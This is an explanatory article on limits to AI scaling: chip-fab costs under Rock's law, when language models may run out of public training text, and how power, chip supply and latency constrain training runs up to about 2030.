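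A retrospective about four years later found a "stark lack of progress" in density, with the best chips only about 35% denser. The roadmap had also moved its target for lines spaced 16 nm apart from 2028 to 2033. Like the date for 450 mm wafers, this target was being postponed about as fast as time passed. The delay may be partly voluntary, because designers found other ways to save space, such as moving power wiring to the back of the chip. The retrospective left open whether scaling had stalled or designers kept finding easier improvements.

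The author also admitted underestimating the SRAM problem. He or she had expected one of many new kinds of memory to replace DRAM, but little had been heard of most of those projects since. DRAM did slightly better than expected, with density still doubling about once a decade. The prediction about spending was right. Even TSMC's 2 nm logic has only a third of the density that the roadmap had implied for 2028, so that target now looks unachievable.

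### When would one factory cost as much as the world economy?

A leading chip factory, or fab, cost about $17 billion in 2020, and under Rock's law that cost doubles about every four years. The world economy was worth about $85 trillion in 2020, and suppose it doubles every 25 years. The crossing formula is simplest here in doublings per year:

t = log₂(85,000/17) / (1/4 − 1/25) = 12.3 / 0.21 ≈ 58.5 years.

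Around 2078, one fab would therefore cost as much as the world economy produces in a year. Growth in fab costs has to slow long before then, because chip makers can spend only what their customers and investors provide.

| Cost of one fab as a share of world output | Year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2031 |
| 0.5% (about the chip industry's total revenue in 2020) | 2042 |
| 1% | 2047 |
| 10% | 2063 |
| 100% | 2078 |

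If the chip industry's share of world output stayed at its 2020 level, by 2042 a single fab would cost as much as the entire industry's annual revenue. Chip revenue has since grown much faster than the economy because of AI, but each doubling of the industry's share delays that date by less than five years.

The cost per chip need not rise with the cost of a fab, because a more expensive fab also produces more. This holds only while companies can fill the fab and pay for all of it at once. A small fab costs much more per chip because its machines can't be scaled down. In 2021 ASML sold its most advanced lithography scanners for about €150 million each, around two and a half times the price of the previous type.

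Fab costs may already be growing more slowly than Rock's law predicts. In 2025 TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, or at most $27.5 billion per fab. Under Rock's law, a fab would cost about $40 billion that year. The comparison is rough because fabs differ in capacity. A company can also spread the cost by waiting longer between process nodes, but transistor density then grows more slowly.

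## Will language models run out of text to train on?

If training compute keeps growing 4x a year, then by about 2028 developers will probably want more good public text for their largest training runs than exists. Growth could continue after that, because developers can reuse text, train larger models on the same text or generate new text, all of which mainly require extra compute. Clock speed and wafer size have already stalled, but the text shortage is still a forecast, and the date in the best-known version has already moved four years later.

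### Why more compute calls for more text

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters. For every token in the text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict the token and four more to work out the adjustments. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore uses

C = 6 · N · D

With a fixed amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more.

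Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked for the best split in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, lists their three methods. They gave models of fixed size different amounts of text, they varied model size while holding compute fixed, and they fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

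L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. For a given C, L is lowest when D is proportional to C^(α/(α+β)) and N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute. All three methods came close to this result.

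The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this number as a calibration from real training runs rather than something that follows neatly from the fitted formula. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

D = √(20 · C / 6).

When compute grows 4x a year, demand for text therefore doubles every year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at only 3% a year.

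### The end of a race for parameters

Before 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to build larger models. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) notes that most large models of that period trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | about 300 billion | 1.7 |
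| Gopher | 280 billion | about 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | about 300 billion | 0.6 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 |

DeepMind (2022) calculated that its model Gopher should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. To test this, DeepMind trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute. Chinchilla beat three larger models on a wide range of tests and was also cheaper to use because it was smaller.

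The parameter count of the largest language model tripled between GPT-3 in 2020 and Megatron-Turing NLG in 2021. Projecting that growth forward would have given about 14 trillion parameters in 2024. Meta's largest model that year, Llama 3.1 405B, had fewer parameters than Megatron-Turing NLG, although it used about 40 times as much training compute. The projection failed because researchers had found that extra parameters were a poor use of compute, not because any resource had run out.

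The same discovery created the demand for text. If developers had kept training on 300 billion tokens, public text would never have become scarce.

### How much text is there?

In November 2022 a group led by Epoch AI compared the growth of training datasets with the supply of text. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, with 2024 as the central estimate. They counted text as high-quality if it had passed some filter, such as peer review for scientific papers or upvotes for web pages. Their stock came to about 9 trillion words, growing 4% to 5% a year. The largest dataset contained 2 trillion words, and dataset sizes were doubling every 16 months. The crossing formula gives

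t = ln(9/2) / (0.53 − 0.04) ≈ 3.1 years,

or late 2025, near the end of their range. They expected the much larger stock of lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050.

The weakest step was the estimate of the stock of text. Books, scientific papers and computer code then made up a third to a half of good datasets, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much of this material there was and assumed its share would stay similar. This meant that the supply of books and papers limited how much web text they counted, even though the web was far larger.

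Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in a revised version of *Will we run out of data?*. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated sources, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Experiments had also shown that a model can be trained on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the usable amount by another factor of two to five. The estimate of the effective stock, adjusted for quality and repetition, rose from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

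A thirtyfold larger stock of text moved the central estimate of when it would run out by only four years, from 2024 to 2028. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a growth rate for datasets of 2.4x a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in supply delays running out by ln 30 / ln 2.4, or 3.9 years.

To estimate the size of the web, Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, ranging from common to rare. They measured how often each appears in a large sample of web pages and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on 1% of sample pages and Google reports 2 billion results, Google's index holds about 200 billion pages. The median estimate across the words was 250 billion pages, with a 95% confidence interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Google's programming interface also reports about twice as many results as its search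 page, so the estimate depends on which source is used.

At roughly 2,000 tokens per page, this gives the 500 trillion tokens that Epoch AI uses for the indexed web. (Epoch AI's summary gives the same number in words, but a token averages about 0.8 words, so the difference is small compared with the uncertainty.) Filtering for quality reduces the total and training on the same text more than once increases it, which leaves about 300 trillion tokens.

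Google's index had shown no clear growth over the previous decade. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, since most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may also limit the size of its index, or the method may miss growth outside Western countries.

The demand estimate gives equal weight to two projections. The first extends the historical growth of datasets. The second projects the largest affordable training run and converts its compute into tokens with the square-root formula, so demand grows more slowly when compute does. In the median case, demand meets supply in 2028, with an 80% confidence interval from 2026 to 2032. The largest run would then use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

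Developers often depart from the ratio of 20. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects many users may train one on far more text than the formula recommends. Researchers call this overtraining. If the ratio is five times as high, a run with the same compute uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and the crossing comes about a year earlier. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that at a ratio 100 times as high, developers would have used up the stock by 2025.

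### What a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need

Epoch AI judged a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030 in terms of power and chips. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need

D = √(20 × 2 × 10²⁹ / 6) ≈ 8.2 × 10¹⁴,

or about 820 trillion tokens, for a model with 41 trillion parameters. That is 2.7 times the central estimate of the stock. Turning the formula round gives the largest run that each estimate of the stock could supply. The last column assumes 4x annual growth from the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for the largest runs in 2024.

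| Effective stock | Largest run at 20 tokens per parameter | Years after 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.0 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.5 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 6.3 |

There would be enough text for the 2030 training run only near the top of the range of estimates. Because training compute grows as the square of the amount of text, a tenfold uncertainty in the amount of text becomes a hundredfold uncertainty in the compute of the largest possible run.

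### What happens after the crossing?

A developer with too little text can still build a larger model than the ratio recommends, and the loss formula gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose for simplicity that both exponents are 0.34, the value Kim and colleagues quote for the original parameter exponent. The parameter term and the text term are then equal at the best split. Adding parameters reduces only the parameter term, so it can at most halve the avoidable loss.

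Halving both terms by increasing parameters and text together would take 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as much of each, and therefore 59 times the compute. Unlimited parameters on a fixed dataset can therefore help no more than a 59-fold increase in the compute of an ordinary run. Villalobos and colleagues reach a similar limit of about two orders of magnitude. The table shows how quickly the returns fall.

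| Compute relative to the crossing | Years after the crossing | Equivalent run with enough text |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.0 | 3.4x |
| 10x | 1.7 | 6.4x |
| 100x | 3.3 | 19x |
| 1,000x | 5.0 | 35x |

In the first two years, the developer loses little performance. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 300 trillion tokens would perform about as well as a run of 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with all the text it needed. But the model trained on limited text would have 110 trillion parameters instead of 41 trillion, so each answer would take 2.7 times as much compute to produce.

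These figures come from extrapolating a formula fitted to models with at most 16 billion parameters, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest diminishing returns rather than a sudden stop. By the fifth year, a thousandfold increase in compute would achieve only as much as a 35-fold increase does today.

### Why sparse models want more text

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. The compute formula, C = 6ND, then counts only the active parameters, so a developer can make the whole model larger without using more compute per token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that, at every compute budget it tested, more sparsity raised the best total number of parameters and lowered the best number of active ones. With fewer active parameters, the same budget can train a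 model on more tokens.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, uses a chart in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) to estimate that a model that uses one expert in eight needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and one that uses one in 32 needs about six times as many. The sixfold ratio raises the total number of tokens by a factor of only √6, or about 2.4, because the number of active parameters falls by the same factor.

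The post gets its ratios by multiplying 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta found best for Llama 3.1 405B. The table applies these ratios to a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the post described as possible in 2026, and to Epoch AI's run for 2030.

| Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Text for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (2022 ratio) | 115 trillion | 820 trillion |
| 40 (Llama 3.1) | 160 trillion | 1,150 trillion |
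| 120 (one expert in 8) | 280 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| 240 (one expert in 32) | 400 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

In the last row, the ideal amount of text for a 2026 run already exceeds the central estimate of the stock. The multiplication assumes that Meta's higher ratio and the effect of sparsity are independent, which is a guess. *Chinchilla Scaling* also cites a finding that better data lower the ideal ratio. Sparsity makes text scarce sooner partly because it lets a model achieve more with the same compute. A sparse model trained on less than its ideal amount of text starts from a lower loss, so it isn't necessarily worse than an ordinary model with the same compute.

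### Reading the same text again

The 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues remain the usual reference on training on repeated text. *q0* (2026) summarises them as showing that repeated text is nearly as valuable as new text for up to about four passes and loses value after that. The revised estimate of 300 trillion tokens uses these results to account for repetition, so multiplying it by four would count the benefit twice.

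It's also uncertain whether four passes would work as well on a much larger dataset. In a comment on *Slowdown After 2028*, a reader pointed out that the experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A dataset of 40 trillion may already contain the same ideas many times in different words, so the first repetition may add less. Another commenter replied that even near-duplicates help with rare facts, which may appear only once in a hundred billion tokens.

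Kim and colleagues tested what happens when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many passes over the text made the models worse at predicting new text, because they began to memorise the training text. Making the models too large had the same effect, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The formula that Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted cannot predict such declines, because they left out most of the runs in which performance got worse.

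The first remedy was stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily with model size, along a curve that levels off at 3.43. The second remedy was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each, averaged this way, had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. With settings tuned for averaging, the loss approached a limit of 3.27 as more of these models were added.

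Kim and colleagues estimate that combining both remedies could match the standard method with 5.17 times less text. If demand for text doubled each year, that would postpone a shortage by about 2.4 years. Running a group of models takes a lot of computation, but they also trained a single small model to imitate eight others, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

More recent work tries to reduce the compute this takes. *q0* replaces separately trained models with snapshots from a single run, because repeating a full-scale training run several times would take too much compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies a different use of spare compute, which is to train a model on other material before ordinary text.

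The main weakness of this research is its small scale. Three hundred trillion tokens is 1.5 million times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments. Their prediction that the savings will persist with more text is itself an extrapolation. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), which revises the earlier recipes for repeated text, used only 100 million unique tokens.

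### Text written by models

Language models already produce an amount of text comparable to what is on the web. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The difficulty is getting text from which a new model can learn something its predecessor had not learned.

Epoch AI argues that language models can generate useful training data because software can check their output. It can test whether a program runs or a calculation is correct, so a developer can generate many attempts and keep the good ones. A model can also spend extra compute on reasoning step by step. Epoch AI assumes that using ten times more compute per answer improves the answer as much as training the model with ten times more compute would.

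The formulas above give the compute needed to generate the text. Suppose the new model has N parameters and the older model that writes its text had a tenth of the training compute. The older model then has √10, or about 3.2, times fewer parameters. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and step-by-step reasoning multiplies this by ten, which makes 2 × (N/3.2) × 10, or about 6.3N FLOP. Training on the token takes 6N FLOP, so generating the text roughly doubles total compute, which is half a year's growth at 4x a year.

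That would be a small drawback for an unlimited supply of text, but when Epoch AI made the estimate in 2024, nobody had shown the method working for the main training of a leading model. Shen and colleagues object that most writing can't be tested the way a program can. If models judge their own essays, errors can pass from one generation of models to the next. Models that train repeatedly on their own output also drift away from human writing and lose its variety, a problem known as model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, but developers then still need a supply of it.

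Rephrasing is a more modest method, in which a model rewrites existing documents in new words. The facts come from the original, so the model has less to invent. For the same reason, rephrasing is probably closer to an improved form of repetition than to new text.

### Pictures, recordings and private messages

Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second of video, these would add about 400 trillion tokens, while public audio would add only 50 to 100 trillion. The 22-token figure is a guess about future methods. One model that Epoch AI cites uses 1,024 tokens per image, and at that rate the same images would yield almost 50 times as many tokens.

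If images and video tripled the usable stock, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, the crossing would come only about 1.6 years later. Video can teach a model to recognise objects, but there is little evidence on how much it improves reasoning in text. Allowing for these uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated the 2030 supply at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, the widest range of the four constraints it examined.

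Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would gravely violate users' privacy, and rival companies control different parts of it. Developers could instead pay people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars, so the limit on human text is partly economic.

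### Are developers short of text now?

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish their dataset sizes, so the evidence comes mostly from developers who release their models openly. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion. Datasets grew about 2.7x a year from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens in 2020 to Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion. If they kept growing at a slower 2.4x a year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2.3 years, in the second half of 2027.

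No known dataset came close to 300 trillion tokens in 2025, the year Villalobos and colleagues projected datasets would reach that size if models were extremely overtrained. This is probably because companies overtrain their small models much more than their large ones. The smallest Llama 3 model was trained on close to 100 times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, but the 70-billion-parameter version was trained on only about ten times the recommended number.

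A shortage of text can affect a developer's plans well before the stock runs out. By the forum post's ratios, a very sparse model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens. A developer with 40 trillion could train on them five times and still have only half that amount. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, published in October 2026, describes the field as "now entering a new data-constrained regime". Its experiments test how to train models when data is limited, so they can't establish whether the largest developers are short of data.

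Slower growth in published dataset sizes wouldn't settle whether text is running out either. Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts at problems. They might buy less text because they have found a better use for the money, just as they found a better use for it than adding parameters in 2022.

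## How large can a training cluster get before power, chips or latency limit it?

By 2030, one developer could probably get enough power and chips for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 4,000 times the size of the largest runs of 2024. Growth of 4x a year leads to the same figure, so the trend in training compute could last until the end of the decade, though with little to spare. Epoch AI reached this conclusion in its 2024 study of four limits, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*

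### Four limits on one training run

The ranges below are 80% confidence intervals for 2030. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, the leading Nvidia chip in wide use in 2024.

| Limit | Supply for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
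| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays in computing and communication) | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit. It called a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP likely to be feasible, but that figure is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the range that power across several sites could support. If the range is roughly symmetrical, the chance of having enough power for such a run is only about even.

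A training run has to fit under all four limits at once. If each limit independently had an 80% chance of allowing the run, the chance that all four would allow it would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Epoch AI assumed that power and chip supply tend to grow together, because a boom in AI investment would raise both. This correlation increases both the chance that the two are sufficient and the chance that they both fall short.

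### Finding the power and the chips

Epoch AI estimated the power available for a single training run in 2030 from the total capacity of American data centres. That capacity was about 40 GW in 2024 (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor). At 15% growth a year, it would reach about 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would grow from 37 GW to about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of this and devote 80% of its share, about 8 GW, to one run.

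The 30 GW estimate for one training run is the difference between two larger numbers, so a small change in the growth rate of total capacity changes it a lot. If capacity grew 10% a year, one run could get only about 3 GW, and at 20%, about 16 GW. Epoch AI considered growth rates from 10% to 30% achievable.

An 8 GW training run would need several sites. In Northern Virginia, the largest US data centre hub, nearly 300 data centres shared about 5 GW. An aluminium smelter, among the most power-intensive industrial plants, needs only about 1 GW.

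A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy about 16 million H100s for six months at 40% of their peak speed. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship up to 2 million in 2024. The bottlenecks were packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not silicon wafers, since those 2 million chips would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant process node. Suppliers had nearly sold out of high-bandwidth memory until 2026, and much of the growth in its output came from switching production lines over from ordinary DRAM.

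Epoch AI projected that AI chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with growth in packaging and memory production. In its median projection, one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a training run, about six times as many as it would need. Chip supply would therefore allow a larger run than power would, but it may be harder to expand quickly. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, while only a few companies can package AI chips or make their memory.

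### From 5,000 times the computation to 6 gigawatts

Epoch AI estimated how much power a training run would need in 2030 by scaling up Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts including the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, so the cluster needed 27 MW. If training runs grew 4.1x a year for six years, the largest run of 2030 would be about 5,000 times as large as Meta's.

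Power needs would grow much less than compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a simpler number format to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes divide the power needed by 24, so a run with 5,000 times Llama's compute would need about 200 times its 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

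| Assumption | Epoch AI's value | Alternative | Power with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4.1x a year (5,000x) | 5x a year (15,600x) | 18 GW |
| Chip efficiency | 28% a year (4x) | 40% a year (7.5x) | 3 GW |
| Number format | 8-bit (2x) | 4-bit (4x) | 3 GW |
| Length of runs | 20% a year (3x) | 10% a year (1.8x) | 10 GW |

Growth in training compute matters most. The difference between 4.1x and 5x looks minor, but over six years it triples the power.

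The efficiency estimate was probably too cautious. In a later white paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had improved by 40% a year, compared with 26% for a broader set of chips. The largest runs generally use leading chips, so the higher rate seems more appropriate.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gives a real saving, but only once. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers Meta used for Llama 3.1. After developers switch, any further saving from the number format requires 4-bit training, which Epoch AI conservatively assumed would not work.

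Longer runs are the most doubtful way to save power. A threefold increase would stretch Llama's 72-day run to about seven months. Algorithms and chips improve in the meantime, so a developer who started later could overtake one who was still training. The paper with EPRI forecasts that growth in run length will slow to between 10% and 20% a year. Developers might then build larger clusters to stay on trend, or accept smaller runs, in which case power demand would not rise.

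If all the alternative assumptions that raise power held at once, and efficiency grew only 26% a year, the run would need about 30 GW. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, based on growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year.

The calculation also assumes that chips in a huge cluster would spend as much of their time on useful work as Llama's 16,000 did.

### Why some steps have to wait

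In each training step, the cluster processes a batch of tokens, averages the adjustments calculated from them and updates the model's parameters. The next step can't start until this update is finished. Within a step, the data also pass through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. More chips can divide the work inside a layer or a batch, but they can't run successive steps at the same time.

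If D is the number of training tokens, B the batch size, L the number of layers and t the shortest possible time per layer, a run must last at least

(D / B) · L · t.

Epoch AI estimated t, the latency per layer, from two delays. One matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an A100, Nvidia's previous leading chip, however small the matrices are. Sharing the result among the eight chips of one server takes another 9.2 microseconds, for a total of 13.7. Each layer needs eight multiplications in sequence, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so t is about 8 × 13.7, or 110 microseconds.

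Epoch AI calculated that the largest model trainable in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters, assuming batches of 60 million tokens and about 120 microseconds per layer in each training step. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or 233 million steps. Each step could last only a tenth of a second, enough time for about 850 layers. The run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Real clusters also have to pass results between servers, which can raise the time per layer to about 400 microseconds and lower the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

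Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. A bigger batch gives a more accurate average, and beyond some size extra accuracy hardly helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula from earlier research for the improvement made by one step:

improvement = maximum / (1 + b_c / b),

where b is the batch size and b_c the critical batch size. When b equals b_c, a step achieves half of the maximum. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so the developer pays for twice the computation and gets only a third more progress per step.

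The critical batch size grows as models improve, because detecting the smaller errors that remain takes more examples, but how fast it grows is uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size rises with the sixth root of training compute, while other researchers found a rate close to the cube root. A run with a thousand times the compute needs about 32 times as many tokens. Under the sixth root, batches would grow 3.2-fold and the run would need ten times as many steps, compared with tenfold larger batches and only 3.2 times as many steps under the cube root.

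The same arithmetic shows whether a developer can spread a run over distant sites to find more power. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre joining America's main data centre hubs. A signal would take 55 milliseconds to travel round it, and each update would need two trips, so a 300-day run could make about 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, the run could reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

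The sites would also have to exchange a lot of data. Sending each update of a model with 16 trillion parameters through one current network switch would take five seconds, which would limit the training run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can raise this limit by installing more switches and fibres, which Epoch AI thought would cost little compared with the chips. Google had already trained a model across several data centres.

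### When chips wait for data

A cluster's chips may spend much of their time waiting for data long before the cluster reaches the latency limit. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiplications and additions a second on 8-bit numbers, but its memory delivers only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second. To stay busy, the chip must do about 300 of these operations for every byte it moves. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes n³ operations and moves about 3n² bytes, which is n/3 operations per byte, so the matrices need about 900 rows to keep the chip busy.

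Dividing the work among more chips makes each chip's matrices smaller. If each dimension of the matrices halves, a chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but still moves a quarter of the data. It must also exchange results with other chips over a network that is slower than its own memory.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how far developers could scale a three-month training run before these delays became serious. With ordinary network links between servers, chips would start to lose much of their useful time above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Specialised high-bandwidth links would raise this threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run within three months.

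The 10³¹ FLOP limit is based on the minimum time per training step. If a model has 100 layers, and each layer needs four multiplications that take 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months would then allow 2.2 billion steps, which with batches of 4 million tokens is enough for a run of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Past the lower threshold, a larger cluster still does more work, but each added chip contributes less. Ten times as many chips do about five times as much work when network capacity is the limit, but adding chips doesn't increase the work done when latency is the limit.

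Epoch AI's training run for 2030 is 20 times larger than the 10²⁸ threshold. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 4.5 times as many parameters, so the cluster could use 4.5 times as many chips without losing efficiency. But it would have to do 20 times the work to finish in three months, and the formulas imply that this would take 1.7 to 2.1 times as many chips as at full efficiency. If power per chip stayed the same, the 6 GW estimate would rise to 10 to 13 GW. Poor data movement could therefore make power a limit sooner.

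In the formula behind the threshold, the largest efficient run grows with the square of both the batch size and the length of the run. Epoch AI's batch size of 60 million tokens, which is based on speculation about GPT-4, is 15 times the one Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume. Using that batch size and a run of nine months instead of three would raise the threshold about 2,000-fold, to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The disagreement about whether data movement matters this decade is mostly about how large a useful batch can be.

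The two studies give similar figures for the final latency limit, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI took its 4.5-microsecond delay from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. Epoch AI also assumes longer delays between servers and larger batches, and their effects on the limit partly cancel out.

### What the plain trend predicts

Pilz and colleagues projected that the largest cluster in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power, then checked whether supply could support it. The chips would be 1% to 27% of projected world production in 2030, and companies had already announced spending on a scale similar to the hardware cost. They considered a 2 GW cluster feasible in 2028 but expected a 9 GW one to run into problems with permits, equipment and local opposition, so they also named power as the main constraint.

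The 9 GW estimate is within the range from Epoch AI and EPRI and 50% higher than the 6 GW in the 2024 study. Several of the same researchers worked on these estimates, using much of the same data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the underlying trends will continue.

Between 2019 and 2025, the leading company-owned clusters had about ten times the computing performance that the largest training runs required, so developers could keep enlarging their runs for a while even if clusters stopped growing.

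### The clusters of 2026

The largest site is ahead of the trend found by Pilz and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW in November, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW. These figures cover only computing hardware, and adding a typical 20% for cooling and other overheads brings New Carlisle to about 1.24 GW, which the trend would reach only in autumn 2027.

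The comparison is rough. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It also counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them, so a 1 GW site may contain several smaller clusters working on different jobs.

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power doubled every ten months, according to a September finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity therefore grew 3.3x a year and power 2.3x, so computing capacity per watt grew about 43% a year. This supports the 40% annual efficiency growth in the paper with EPRI rather than the 28% in the 2024 calculation.

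The sites now under construction suggest slower growth. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW of computing hardware in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept growing at its recent pace, it would be about 3,600 MW by then. Projects that haven't broken ground may close part of the gap, because Epoch AI leaves them out until construction starts, and developers have finished some large sites in less than two years.

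Companies are also adding capacity across many sites. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate programme has about 7 GW of planned capacity towards its 10 GW target. The largest Stargate site in Epoch AI's ranking of planned capacity accounts for only 1.75 GW. To use several gigawatts for one training run, OpenAI would have to connect sites as Epoch AI described.

### Which limit is closest?

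The crossing formula gives a rough date for when a training run would need more power than a single site can supply. The 2024 calculation implies that a run's power needs grow about 2.4x a year. Starting from Llama's 27 MW in mid-2024, a run that followed this trend would need about 220 MW in November 2026, less than a fifth of what New Carlisle can supply. If the record for site power kept doubling every ten months, it would grow almost as fast as demand, and demand would take about 30 years to catch up.

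If sites grow about 1.7x a year, the slower rate implied by those under construction, a single site would become too small for the largest training run in mid-2031. If developers could use only half of a site for one run, this would happen in autumn 2029. A single site is therefore likely to become too small around the end of the decade, but only if construction slows as current plans suggest.

Chips could become scarce at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity in 2025, and that this capacity grows 2.3x a year. The 2024 study put the most that one developer could devote to a run at about 26%. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, the crossing comes after

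t = ln(26/2.5) / (ln 4.5 − ln 2.3) ≈ 3.5 years,

or around 2029. If runs also became 20% longer each year, they would need fewer chips at once, and the crossing would move to 2030.

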